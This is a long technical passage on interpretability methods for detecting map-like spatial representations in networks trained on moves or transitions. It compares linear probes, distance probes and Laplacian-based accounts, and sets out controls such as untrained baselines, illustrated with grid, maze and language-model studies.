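With h = (2x + 1, x + y), a linear probe reads both coordinates exactly, but a place farther away on the map can have a closer activation. The activation of (0, 0) is at a distance of 2 from that of (0, 2), which is two rows away, and √5, or about 2.24, from that of the adjacent place (1, 0). The table gives scores for this code and four others on a 3 by 3 grid, using straight-line map distances. The linear probe is tested by holding out each place in turn.

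| Activation for column x, row y | Linear probe, R² | Rank correlation | Three-place accuracy | Adjacency AUC | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11 |
| (2x + 1, x + y) | 1 | 0.68 | 79% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| (x, y, and 0 or 10 as on a chessboard) | 1 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| (x) alone | 1 for columns, −0.70 for rows | 0.60 | 74% | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Nine perpendicular vectors | −0.27 | undefined | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

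The linear probe gives the first three codes the same perfect score, although distances in the chessboard code are almost useless. That code's AUC is below chance because connected places always have different colours, which puts their activations far apart. Conversely, the second and fourth codes have similar distance scores, although the second contains the whole map and the fourth has lost the rows. When the vectors are perpendicular, all distances are equal, so there is no ranking to correlate with distances on the map.

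Beckmann and colleagues studied a real example, a network trained on Manhattan taxi rides. They fitted a linear readout to its average activations for 80% of the intersections, and at layer 6 the readout predicted the latitude and longitude of the remaining intersections with an R² of 0.988. At layer 18, they compared pairs of intersections with the same legal moves. Average cosine similarity was 0.290 for the fifth of pairs closest on the map and 0.213 for the farthest fifth, so nearness on the map made only a modest difference. The contrast is less clean than in the table because the two results come from different layers.

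The same layer, layer 18, did much better on a comparison of three intersections. For each intersection, the test took two others with the same legal moves, the one with the most similar activation and one chosen at random. The one with the most similar activation was closer on the map 85.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is compatible with the earlier one because it uses only each intersection's most similar partner, while the earlier one averages over many pairs, most of which are barely related in the activations.

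In one case, agreement between distances does guarantee a linear readout. Suppose D = k·M for every pair, where M is straight-line distance and k is a constant. For any reference place a,

(hᵢ − h_a)·(hⱼ − h_a) = ½(Dᵢₐ² + Dⱼₐ² − Dᵢⱼ²)

so the distances determine all the inner products, and with them the angles. The activations must then form a flat copy of the map, enlarged by k and rotated somehow within the activation space. A linear probe can undo this, and three places that are not on one line are enough to fit it.

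A perfect rank correlation is a weaker condition. Suppose five places along a corridor have the codes 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. The distance between two codes is the square root of the number of steps between the places, so the distances are in the correct order. But if the last place is left out of the fit, the probe has no weight for the fourth digit and puts the last place on top of the fourth. In a longer corridor with the far half held out, the probe would put all the held-out places at the boundary.

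### Straight lines, city blocks and shortest paths

On an open grid, city-block distance equals the length of the shortest path, but it has no simple relationship to straight-line distance. On a unit square, the shortest paths from one corner to the others have lengths 1, 1 and 2, which match the squared straight-line distances. For three places in a row, each one unit apart, the shortest path between the ends has length 2, which matches the straight-line distance but not its square, 4.

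No set of activations can make Euclidean distance equal path length, even on a single city block. If the corners are a, b, e and d in order, a and e would have to be 2 apart and b would have to be 1 from each, which puts b halfway between them. The same is true of d, so b and d would coincide, although their path distance is 2. Squared Euclidean distance can equal path length, for example if the network uses one corridor code like the one above for the columns and another for the rows.

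A perfect copy of the map can therefore score below 1. On a 3 by 3 grid, if the activations equal the true coordinates, the Euclidean distances between them have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with city-block distances. A score slightly below 1 may be due only to the choice of map distance.

The choice of distance matters more when the map has walls, and places on opposite sides of a long wall are the best pairs for testing which distance the activations follow. No version of D can capture the effect of one-way streets, because the route from A to B may be longer than the route back, while ‖h_A − h_B‖ is the same in both directions.

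On the scale of the Earth, even straight-line distance is ambiguous. Two places on the equator at longitudes 179° east and 179° west are 358 degrees apart on a flat map but only about 220 km apart on the globe. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained linear probes to predict landmarks' positions in three dimensions instead of latitude and longitude, and measured errors in a straight line through the Earth. Distance along the surface ranks pairs in the same order as distance through the Earth, so using it instead would change a Pearson correlation but not a rank correlation.

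### Offsets, scale and dominant directions

Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves D unchanged but can change cosine similarity, which some studies use in place of distance. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean the cosine is −1. Researchers who use cosines should therefore centre the activations first, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

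Multiplying all activations by 10 does not affect correlations or three-place accuracy, but it multiplies the raw Dirichlet energy by 100. Raw energies from different layers are therefore not comparable, and an adjacency threshold fitted at one layer may be meaningless at another. Rescaling each dimension separately changes which places are close. It prevents a few large dimensions from dominating the result, but it also inflates dimensions that contain mostly noise. *ICLR* found a noisier version of the same overall pattern with standardised activations.

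A distance probe can miss a map if the activations vary more in directions unrelated to it. *ICLR* shuffled the seven days of the week, arranged them in a new ring, and gave a language model neighbouring pairs from it. The two directions in which the activations varied most still held the ordinary calendar ring, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the new neighbours well. Distances over the full activation would mostly have reflected the calendar, although a probe restricted to the third and fourth directions could have recovered the new ring.

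Time can be such a direction. The networks in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* encode x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves so far. Suppose an activation consisted of just these three numbers, equally scaled. The activations at the starting point after 2 moves and after 20 moves would then be 2.3 apart, because log t differs. After 20 moves, the activations at the starting point and two columns east would be only 0.1 apart. A distance probe that mixed walks of different lengths would detect almost no map. Comparing activations only at equal t would solve this.

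A network may also encode short and long distances along different directions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined how MolmoBot, a robot-control model, encodes the distance to its target. Linear probes for short and for long distances had nearly perpendicular weights. On artificial activations with a single distance direction, the same probes had nearly parallel weights, except at the shortest cutoffs between the two ranges. This result concerns one quantity rather than a map of places. If a spatial network did something similar, a single correlation over all pairs of places would mix two geometries, and reporting near and far pairs separately would reveal this.

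Averaging over visits causes a less obvious problem. If each visit adds independent noise with total variance σ² to the activation, and place i has nᵢ visits, then the squared distance between two averages is on average

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² + σ²/nᵢ + σ²/nⱼ

Rarely visited places therefore appear farther from all other places. On a 3 by 3 grid, a random walk visits a corner, the middle of an edge and the centre in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, and the corners are also farthest from the other places on the map. Even if the true activations were nine perpendicular vectors of equal length, this noise alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.45.

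One remedy is to use the same number of visits for every place. Another is to split each place's visits into two halves, average the activations within each half, and replace the squared distance with (hᵢ′ − hⱼ′)·(hᵢ″ − hⱼ″), where ′ and ″ mark the halves. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so its contribution to this product averages to zero.

### How much evidence 100 places provide

The 4,950 distances between pairs of 100 places are not independent observations. Each place belongs to 99 pairs, so if its activation is unusual, all 99 distances are unusual together. On a flat map, 197 numbers determine every distance. The places have 200 coordinates in total, two each, and we subtract three because shifting and rotating the whole map leaves the distances unchanged.

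If the pairs are treated as independent, the standard error of a zero correlation is about 0.014, so even a chance correlation of 0.03 would count as significant. Significance tests should instead shuffle which activation belongs to which place (a permutation test), and error bars should come from leaving out places or, better, from repeating the experiment with newly trained networks.

The same dependence affects how researchers test a learned distance. If they hold out a random 20% of pairs, almost every place in the test pairs also appears in dozens of training pairs, so the probe could easily have fitted each place individually. Holding out 20 of the 100 places leaves only 190 pairs for testing, but a good score on them shows that the learned distance also works for places not used to fit the probe.

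### Mazes

Few experiments train a network on explicit state-action data and also measure distances. In one that does, *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave a recurrent network the current place and the intended action, and trained it to predict the next place and whether there would be a reward. The maze was a binary tree with 127 places, 64 of them dead ends six moves from the root. Some agents mostly explored, while others often headed for the expected reward.

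The researchers then studied z, a vector of 16 numbers that represents the network's expectation about the coming move. They cut the agents' paths into stretches that led only away from the root or only towards it, and computed three scores:

- the absolute rank correlation between depth in the maze and position along the stretch's main direction in activation space
- the share of each z's nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, inward or outward
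- tortuosity, the total length of the path through activation space divided by the distance between its two ends, so that a straight path scores 1

Averaged over 30 training runs, the exploring agents did better on all three. When the same network was trained on the recorded routes of real mice, it also tended to score better for mice that had spread their visits more widely.

These scores are weaker evidence of a map than a correlation over all pairs would be. A vector containing only the depth and the direction of travel could score perfectly on all three, although it would not distinguish any of the 64 dead ends, some of which are 12 moves apart. The first score is also high by chance, because taking the absolute value makes negative correlations positive. It averages 0.67 for three states in random order. A path can also be faithful without being straight. In the exact tree code described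 above, a path of four moves has a tortuosity of 2. The difference between the two kinds of agents is still informative if their stretches had similar lengths, but it reflects the order of moves along a branch more than the layout of the whole maze.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues made an older comparison in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers on text that listed a maze's connections in random order, then a start, a target and the shortest path between them. Each grid cell had its own token, such as (1,3), and the model received no information about what the numbers meant. After training, cells close together in city-block distance had embeddings that were close together, but this relationship disappeared at longer distances.

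City-block distance was the right choice here, rather than path length, because every training example had a new maze. A cell's fixed embedding therefore could not encode the walls, but it could encode the underlying grid, which was always the same. Every connection listed in the data joined two neighbouring cells, so together the connections described that grid.

The model in this comparison was trained only on mazes without forks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found spatially ordered embeddings in it, but linear probes on its later activations did not find a clear representation of the walls of the maze it was solving. The probes did find one in another model that was trained on mazes with forks.

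### A simulated city

The largest raw-distance correlations in this area come from a model that received distances as training data. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) scattered 1,024 named places over a simulated city of 100 by 100 km and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in two stages. The first stage used sentences stating the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. One such sentence is enough to locate a place relative to a known one, and the training set covered 80% of all pairs, which gave about 800 statements per place. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can assemble stated measurements into a map, an easier task than inferring one from moves.

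The model did assemble them, and it predicted the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. Distances between the activations for place names had a rank correlation of 0.905 and a Pearson correlation of 0.899 with the straight-line distances in the city. With only 40% of the pairs in training, both correlations fell, to 0.750 and 0.757. But a nonlinear probe tested on held-out places still read the coordinates with an R² of about 1.00, although its average error rose from 1.18 to 2.13 km.

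In another version, Xia and colleagues trained the model only on questions and answers, and computed the loss only on the answers. The model predicted unseen distances even more accurately, with an error of 0.003%, but the correlations between activation distances and city distances were at most 0.07. The researchers attribute these low correlations to the names no longer contributing to the loss, which meant that training did not organise their activations directly. A model can evidently answer distance questions well without giving nearby places nearby activations, at least at the tokens that name them.

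Xia and colleagues also joined the activations of two places into one long vector and trained probes to predict the distance between them. A nonlinear probe succeeded, with an R² of 1.00, but a linear probe reached only 0.20. That is no evidence against a linear map, because a linear probe on the joined vector can only compute

f(i) + g(j)

that is, one score for the first place plus one for the second. Any such sum satisfies f(a) + g(a) + f(b) + g(b) = f(a) + g(b) + f(b) + g(a). For real distances, the left side is 0, since each place is at distance 0 from itself, and the right side is twice the distance from a to b. As in the grid experiment of Arghal and colleagues, the linear probe lacks the necessary products of coordinates.

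Such a sum predicts distance best when it gives central places low scores and outlying places high ones, because central places are closer to other places on average. For places spread evenly over a square, the maximum R² from this is about 0.23, which is close to the observed 0.20. In the same model, a linear probe for the coordinates of single places had an R² of 0.97 for one coordinate and 0.99 for the other.

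The second stage trained the model on shortest routes, written as instructions to follow, for example, a named road north for 2 km and then another east for 10 km. These are closer to transition data, although they still state the length of every leg. After this stage, the nonlinear probe's average error for the coordinates of place names rose from 1.18 to 3.54 km. The error was 11.29 km for a model trained only on routes, without the first stage, compared with 39.19 km for the original language model. Training on routes alone therefore produced a coarse encoding of location.

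The choice of probe mattered more along a route. In the model trained on both stages, a nonlinear probe's estimate of the current position was off by 3.01 km on average, compared with 18.68 km for a linear probe. Xia and colleagues compared raw activation distances only for models trained on stated distances, so it is unclear from their results whether learning routes alone would also bring the activations of nearby places together.

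## How training on transitions can shape the distances

Next-token prediction rewards only correct predictions, which a network could make from a table of memorised moves without giving nearby places nearby activations. If a spatial layout forms anyway, it must be a by-product of training, and at least three processes could produce it. Places that often follow each other may get similar vectors. The network may add up the agent's past moves, which gives its displacement from the start. Or places that allow the same moves may get similar vectors because they lead to the same predictions. These processes produce different distances, so a distance probe can sometimes show which of them shaped a network.

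### Neighbours that predict each other

Suppose a network consists of one vector h_u for each place. Its score for v following u is h_u·h_v, and it converts the scores into probabilities. When the training data contain the connection u–v, a training step adds a little of h_v to h_u and a little of h_u to h_v. It also subtracts a little of every place's vector, in proportion to the probability that the network gave that place. Early in training all the vectors are short, so the probabilities are about equal. If every place also has the same number of neighbours, as on a ring, the total change in h_u is proportional to

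(average of the neighbours' vectors) − (average of all vectors)

On a ring of 15 places, each component of the vectors assigns one number to each place. If these numbers form a single wave around the ring, replacing each number with the average of its two neighbours gives the same wave multiplied by cos 24° = 0.91. The factor is 0.67 for two waves around the ring, and −0.98 for numbers that nearly alternate between plus and minus. Each pattern grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its factor, so the single wave soon dominates. It has a sine and a cosine version, and plotting one against the other draws a circle, so the vectors reproduce the whole ring even though the network was trained only on single connections.

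On a map of any shape, the counterparts of these slow waves are the leading eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. To find them, give each place i a number fᵢ so that connected places differ as little as possible, which means minimising

Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed over all connections

This is the Dirichlet energy for one dimension. Without further conditions, the best solution would give every place the same number, so we require Σfᵢ = 0 and Σfᵢ² = 1. At the minimum, every place then satisfies

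Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ) = λfᵢ, summed over the neighbours j of i

In matrix form this is (D − A)f = λf, where A marks the connections and D has each place's number of neighbours on its diagonal. D − A is the graph Laplacian. The energy of a solution equals its λ, so the best axis has the smallest λ above zero, and each later axis has the next smallest.

### A corridor of four cells

In a corridor of four cells, the smallest nonzero λ is 0.586, and the cells have the values

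0.924, 0.383, −0.383, −0.924

These values are determined only up to a common factor. At the first cell, which has one neighbour, the equation holds because 0.924 − 0.383 = 0.541, which is 0.586 × 0.924. The three steps along the corridor are equally long on the map, but with these values their lengths are 0.541, 0.765 and 0.541. Each end cell sits closer to its neighbour because no other cell is pulling on it. On a 4 by 4 grid, using these values for both columns and rows gives the squeezed arrangement that had a lower normalised energy than the true map.

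For a corridor of n cells, the value of cell i is cos(π(i − ½)/n). *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026) notes that cosines of this kind are the Laplacian eigenvectors of any rectangular grid with reflecting edges. The distortion grows with the corridor's length. In a corridor of 20 cells, the middle step is 6.4 times as long as the end steps, and the first cell is closer to the fourth than the two middle cells are to each other. A distance probe would get many such comparisons wrong, but the distortion would barely affect a linear probe. A linear probe fitted to all the cells predicts position with an R² of 0.995 in a four-cell corridor and above 0.985 in a corridor of any length.

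The grid that *ICLR* found in a language model was also stretched in the middle. Frequent visits to central words could be the reason, but the stretching can also occur without them, since the Laplacian counts every connection once and still produces it.

A second version of the matrix fits random walks more directly. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) uses I − D⁻¹A, where D⁻¹A contains the probabilities of a random walk's next step. For the four-cell corridor it gives 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the middle step is now twice as long as the others. Wherever the agent is, its expected value after one random step is half its present value. Other patterns fade faster or flip sign, so this one contains the most lasting information about which end of the corridor the agent is in.

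DeepWalk is an older method that learns a vector for each node of a network from random walks. It relies mainly on the leading eigenvectors of these step probabilities, according to *Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection* (2026). With a limited number of walks, it recovers the first K directions reliably only if the Kth eigenvalue is clearly separated from the next. Finer details of a map would therefore tend to be noisier than its overall shape.

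### Long rooms

In a rectangular room of length W and width H, the smooth patterns are products of a cosine along the length and a cosine along the width. A pattern with k₁ half-waves along the length and k₂ along the width has

λ = (k₁π/W)² + (k₂π/H)²

The smoothest pattern is one half-wave along the length. The next could be one half-wave across the width, with λ = (π/H)², or two half-waves along the length, with λ = (2π/W)². The pattern with two half-waves has the smaller λ when W is more than 2H. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning* that the first two axes then both follow the long side.

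The second axis adds no information about where a place is, because it is a function of the first (cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1). Plotting the two against each other gives a parabola instead of a rectangle. *Manifold learning* (2023) warns that such a "horseshoe" may be an artefact rather than a property of the data. The width first appears at position W/H, rounded up, according to Chen and Meilă (2019) in *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios*.

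On a 10 by 4 grid, the first three values of λ are 0.098, 0.382 and 0.586, and only the third axis distinguishes the rows. The four cells in each column fall on the same point on the first two axes. A linear probe on those axes could recover the column but would predict the row no better than guessing its mean. A network that predicts moves correctly must represent the row somewhere, but a researcher who plots only the two strongest directions could see a curve and conclude that the network has no map.

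### Lookup tables and geometric storage

The derivation above used a network that cannot store a lookup table, but real networks can. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied which kind of storage real networks end up using when they memorise only connections. Besides large graphs, the researchers used four small ones: a 4 by 4 grid, a ring of 15 places, a star of four short paths, and an irregular graph in two pieces. They trained a small transformer, a small Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), and a plain linear network with one layer between its input and output embeddings. In all three, the embeddings came to reflect the overall layout of the graph.

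Telling this apart from a lookup table takes some care. Places along a path could have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Neighbours are then √2 apart and all other pairs are 2 apart. An adjacency classifier would be perfect, but nothing would distinguish two steps from ten. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore combined several tests:

- **Pictures in two or three dimensions.** These can show a global layout that the embeddings lack, because the method that flattens them may add it.
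- **Cosine similarities between all pairs.** On the ring, similarity fell gradually towards the opposite place, as it should for a global layout. The test can miss a layout if the embeddings also contain much fine detail.
- **Projections onto the graph's eigenvectors.** Random embeddings have about equal strength along all of them, while a global layout is strongest along the leading ones.
- **Geometric margin.** In the linear network, the researchers replaced the middle layer with one that can rescale or flip the embeddings' main directions but cannot mix them. If every neighbour still outscores every other place, the margin is positive and the embeddings themselves contain the graph. A negative margin is less conclusive, since a different rescaling might have worked.

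The researchers then tried to explain why the layout forms, and argued against four explanations. The layout formed even in networks trained on connections alone, which counts against the explanation that the network needs it for a harder task, such as finding paths. In the large graph of separate paths, the end of each path had an embedding close to the first step's, although the two never occurred in the same example.

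The small networks could memorise every connection with frozen embeddings, which leave only a lookup table, so a lack of room for such a table does not seem to explain the layout. The layout also did not depend on weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorisation. A lookup table does have a disadvantage in the large path-finding task, which a transformer with frozen embeddings failed to learn even after 50,000 passes through the data.

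A lookup table does not seem harder to find by gradient descent than a layout. The linear network with frozen embeddings learned a lookup table in two steps, while a layout took about 200. The comparison is not exact, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no layout formed, while the 200-step figure came from rates of 0.01 and 0.001.

The last explanation is that a layout is more compact than a lookup table. By the researchers' estimate, the total size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) needs to be at most √E for a lookup table and at least √V for a layout, where E is the number of connections and V is the number of places. On a ring, E and V are equal, and storing both directions of each connection raises the table's bound only by a factor of √2. Compactness therefore hardly favours a layout on a ring. This argument against the explanation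 is weaker for open spaces, which have more connections per place. A 4 by 4 grid has 24 connections and 16 places, and large grids have almost two connections per place.

It remains unexplained why a model learns a layout when a lookup table would also work, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the layout itself to the Laplacian. They trained a two-layer model like the one at the start of this section, with 100 numbers per place and no regularisation, and it still used only two dimensions for the ring and two for the grid. Its embeddings settled along the leading eigenvectors, where the remaining prediction errors cancelled out and training stopped. They support this account with experiments and a partial proof. But the two-layer model cannot hold an ordinary lookup table, so it cannot show whether a deeper network would favour a table or a layout. They suspect that transformers learn a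 mixture of the two, because the transformers' layouts were less tidy than the two-layer model's.

The outcome also depends on training settings unrelated to the space. On the ring, the linear network had a geometric margin of +7.87 when its embeddings started with small random values and the learning rate was 0.01. With much larger starting values and a learning rate of 0.0001, the margin was −0.75 and the embeddings stayed nearly perpendicular. Raising the learning rate, or adding weight decay or dropout, restored a layout. A distance probe may therefore find no map only because of how the network was initialised, so a negative result from one training set-up is weak evidence about the data.

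### Neighbours that end up far apart

Some networks in the study had a zigzag layout, in which neighbouring places were far apart and places two steps away were close together. This is a side effect of scoring with h_u·h_v, which always gives a place a high score with itself, so the network would predict that the agent stays where it is. If the agent never stays put in the data, the network can correct the error by adding a component that alternates in sign between neighbouring places and has a negative weight in the score. This lowers the score for staying and raises the scores of the neighbours.

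Grids favour alternating patterns because their cells can be coloured like a chessboard, with every move going from one colour to the other. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ in the connection matrix A, flipping its sign on the black cells gives a pattern with eigenvalue −λ. In the four-cell corridor, the strongest pair has eigenvalues of 1.62 and −1.62. If a network can use eigenvalues of both signs, training favours the alternating version as strongly as the original. The two-layer model with shared embeddings cannot use negative eigenvalues, but networks with a layer in between, or with separate input and output embeddings, can.

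This is close to the chessboard code discussed earlier, which gives misleading results with distance probes but not with linear ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that connecting each place to itself mostly removed the zigzags. In the corridor, this changes 1.62 and −1.62 to 2.62 and −0.62, so the alternating pattern becomes much weaker. Data in which the agent sometimes bumps into a wall and stays put contain such connections, and so might give cleaner distances.

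### Straighter paths in a language model

A language model's weights don't change when it receives a walk in its prompt, so the training argument does not apply directly. But its activations change as the walk gets longer. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B random walks over 36 words on a 6 by 6 grid, followed by a short new walk. They measured the angle by which the path through activation space turned at each word. With more context, the model gave higher scores to the correct neighbours, and paths in the middle layers became straighter. The correlation between neighbour scores and straightening was 0.99 across five context lengths.

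Paths would straighten in this way if unrelated word vectors changed into a map. Away from the edges, a random walk on a flat grid is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or reverse, so it turns by 90° on average. If the places instead have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average turn is 135°. The straightening is therefore consistent with a map forming, but paths can straighten for other reasons, and the same models also produced straighter paths for ordinary text.

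### Adding up the moves

If the data include the moves by name, a network can also obtain a layout by adding up the moves, without comparing places. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* studied this in a setting where the best possible prediction is known exactly. A walker starts at the origin of an open lattice and makes 20 moves. In the simplest version, it must end at the origin, and all paths that do so are equally likely. The networks received up to eight moves at a time, without place names.

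The need to return makes position useful for prediction. Let u = x + y and v = x − y, so that every move changes both u and v by +1 or −1. With τ moves left, the probability of a move that changes them by Δu and Δv is

¼ (1 − uΔu/τ)(1 − vΔv/τ)

After six moves, a walker three columns east and one row north of the start has 14 moves left. The formula gives the next move a 37% chance of being west, 28% south, 20% north and 15% east. The order of the earlier moves does not affect these probabilities. The 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves lead to only 64 places. A network that encodes the walker's place and the number of moves made can predict the rest of the walk as well as possible.

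The transformers reached the lowest possible loss. Their first attention layer averages past moves, which produces a layout (x/t, y/t and roughly log t) that differs from a Laplacian one. At any fixed t, equal steps on the map remain equal in the activations up to the edge of the visited area, and a long room keeps its width. If the vectors for north and east are also perpendicular and equally long, activation distances are proportional to straight-line distances.

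Two other versions of the task used the same lattice. In one, the walker ended at either (−4, 0) or (4, 0). In the other, it returned to the origin but had to avoid obstacles at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0). After the first attention layer, the networks represented the lattice similarly in all three versions. The feed-forward layer that followed then adapted this representation to the task. On held-out states, the R² of a linear probe for the three coordinates fell to between 0.64 and 0.86 in the versions without obstacles, and to between 0.08 and 0.75 with obstacles. A researcher who probed only the end of the network could have concluded that some of these transformers barely encode position.

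At (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the obstacles block the way east and west, and north and south are equally likely. The next-step predictions are therefore identical at all three places, although the walks continue differently afterwards. A network that kept only what it needs to predict the next token could give all three the same activation. Yet x/t, y/t and log t, which together distinguish the three places, still accounted for most of the variance after attention. This evidence comes from the overall fit, and comparing the three places directly would be a stronger test.

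The transformer does not have to keep these places apart at that moment, because it can attend to all the earlier moves when it makes its next prediction. It does so because averaging takes little compute and works the same way everywhere. A recurrent network cannot go back to earlier moves, so it must carry the difference forward in its current state or it will make errors later.

Even so, the recurrent networks had less map-like activations than the transformers. The study trained 60 recurrent networks, and most reached almost the same loss as the transformers. Linear probes could read the coordinates from the recurrent networks' states, but in the reverse regression, the three coordinates explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% to 99% for the transformers. Distances between activations depend on all of the variance, so a distance probe could rate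 a recurrent network well below a transformer even if both track position equally well.

### Places with the same legal moves

The last layer of a network computes scores for the next token using a fixed set of weighted sums of the activation. If two places require the same prediction, their activations must produce the same sums. The activations can still differ in directions that don't affect those sums, but such differences don't improve the next prediction. When the next token is a move, training may therefore bring the activations for places with the same legal moves (the same affordance) closer together.

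Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this tendency by studying how networks generalise. In one environment, an agent could go left, go right or stay in a corridor with up to five positions. They trained five types of network on sequences of moves, and all predicted legal moves 100% of the time. Then they assigned each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and checked which labels it gave to other walks. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If a network treats two positions as distinct, its labels for them should agree only by chance.

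The researchers scored disagreement between the labels from 0 (they always agree) to 1 (they agree only by chance). For the transformer, the score was 0.63 for different positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for positions with different legal moves. For Mamba, it was 0.76 and 0.93. The score was higher for positions with different legal moves in all five types of network, and the difference was statistically significant.

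However, the corridor is a poor test for separating the effect of legal moves from the effect of nearness. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are the only ones that share their legal moves, and they are next to each other. Pairs of these positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs with different legal moves. A network that generalised from each position to nearby ones would show the same kind of gap.

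Evidence from Othello avoids this geometry problem. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the full board after a sequence of moves. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. In the labelling test, the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, so general similarity could explain some of this gap.

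A related effect can start early in training. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that the early layout of token embeddings followed simple statistics such as which tokens come next. The effect on a map depends on the form of the data. In the walk a EAST b SOUTH e, a move follows each place name, so places with the same legal moves have similar statistics. In a walk that lists only places, a b e, the next token is a neighbour, so places that share neighbours have similar statistics. Adjacent places on a grid never share a neighbour, but places two steps apart do. Here a and e share both b and d, so early embeddings could place a closer to e than to b, which is again the chessboard pattern.

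The transformers on the lattice kept places with identical predictions apart, but this obstacle result is compatible with grouping by legal moves because the two findings come from different parts of the computation. The coordinates were clearest after the first attention layer, while fine-tuning tests what a network produces at its output. One network can have both coordinates and grouping by legal moves, as the random-walk model on 4 by 4 grids did. The Manhattan model that Beckmann and colleagues examined also combines coordinates with grouping by affordance.

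### One small maze, three sets of distances

A four-cell maze shows how much the predictions differ. It consists of cells a, b, d and e from the corner of the 3 by 3 grid, with a wall between a and b, so the only path from a to b goes through d and e. This is the four-cell corridor bent into a U. The table gives the distances that each process would produce on its own. The distances for neighbours that predict each other come from the smoothest Laplacian axis. The distances for legal moves come from representing each cell as four numbers, one per direction, with 1 for a legal move and 0 otherwise.

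| Pair | Shortest path | Neighbours predict each other | Added-up moves | Same legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (wall between) | 3 | 1.85 | 1 | 0 |
| a and d | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.73 |
| d and e | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.41 |
| a and e | 2 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

The two cells separated by the wall are the farthest pair in one column and the closest in another. The wall doesn't affect the sum of the moves, because going south, east and north leaves the agent one cell east of where it started.

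A trained network may well combine these codes. If each occupies its own perpendicular directions, the squared distances add up:

D² = αD₁² + βD₂² + γD₃²

In a larger maze, a researcher could fit the three weights separately at each layer. The data also limit the possibilities, since a network that receives only unlabelled connections has no directions to add up, and one that receives only moves has no place names whose embeddings could move closer together.

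## Controls against maps supplied by the probe or the data

A probe can find a map in a network that has not learned one. The agent's moves may already add up to its position. The probe may also interpolate a missing place from its neighbours or memorise the coordinates. Counting which places occur together in the walks can produce a layout without any network. Each of these false positives needs its own control, because a result can pass one control and still fail another.

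### Positions that are already in the moves

On an open grid, an agent's column relative to its start is the number of EAST moves minus the number of WEST moves. A network can make this difference linearly readable without any training. In an untrained transformer, each token has a random embedding, and the first attention layer's small random weights make it attend to all tokens so far about equally. Its output is therefore close to the average of their embeddings, multiplied by a fixed matrix. Leaving out that matrix, the activation after t moves is

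h = (n_E e_E + n_W e_W + n_N e_N + n_S e_S) / t

where n_E is the number of EAST moves and e_E is the embedding of EAST.

Four random embedding vectors with hundreds of dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. A probe can then use weights w with w·e_E = 1, w·e_W = −1 and 0 for the other two products, so that w·h = (n_E − n_W)/t. This is the x/t coordinate that the trained networks in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* encoded. If all walks have the same length, this coordinate gives the column exactly.

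Testing on held-out places does not expose this false positive, because the formula works everywhere on the grid. A distance probe can also succeed. Suppose the four embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, and the researcher averages the activations over many random walks to each place, all of the same length. The distances between these averages are then almost proportional to straight-line distances, at least for places much closer to the start than the farthest the agent could have reached.

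The untrained-network control, run on the same walks and with the same split, detects maps supplied by either the probe or the data. If the trained network's score is the best of twelve layers, the untrained network's score should be too. Repeating the control with several random initialisations shows how much this baseline varies.

Training can change the activations even when an untrained network already scores high. In an untrained network, for unconstrained random walks of one length, the variance of h is split equally among the column, the row, and the balance between horizontal and vertical moves, so column and row explain two thirds of it. In the trained grid-walker networks, opposite moves had opposite vectors, which removes the third part. Training therefore made position dominate the activations, although a probe could have read it before.

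When the data name the places, the researcher's averaging of activations over visits can produce another false positive. Suppose walks on the 3 by 3 grid list only places, and an untrained network averages over the tokens so far. The activation at a then contains the random embedding of the place visited just before, b or d. Averaged over many visits, this part is the mean of the embeddings of b and d. For e, it is the mean of the embeddings of b, d, f and h. These two means have a cosine of 0.71, although all nine embeddings are perpendicular. Longer contexts bring in wider neighbourhoods, so a rough layout can appear. Averaging may partly explain a result from Beckmann and colleagues, whose coordinate readout for Manhattan had an R² of 0.988 on the trained network but still reached about 0.5 on an untrained one.

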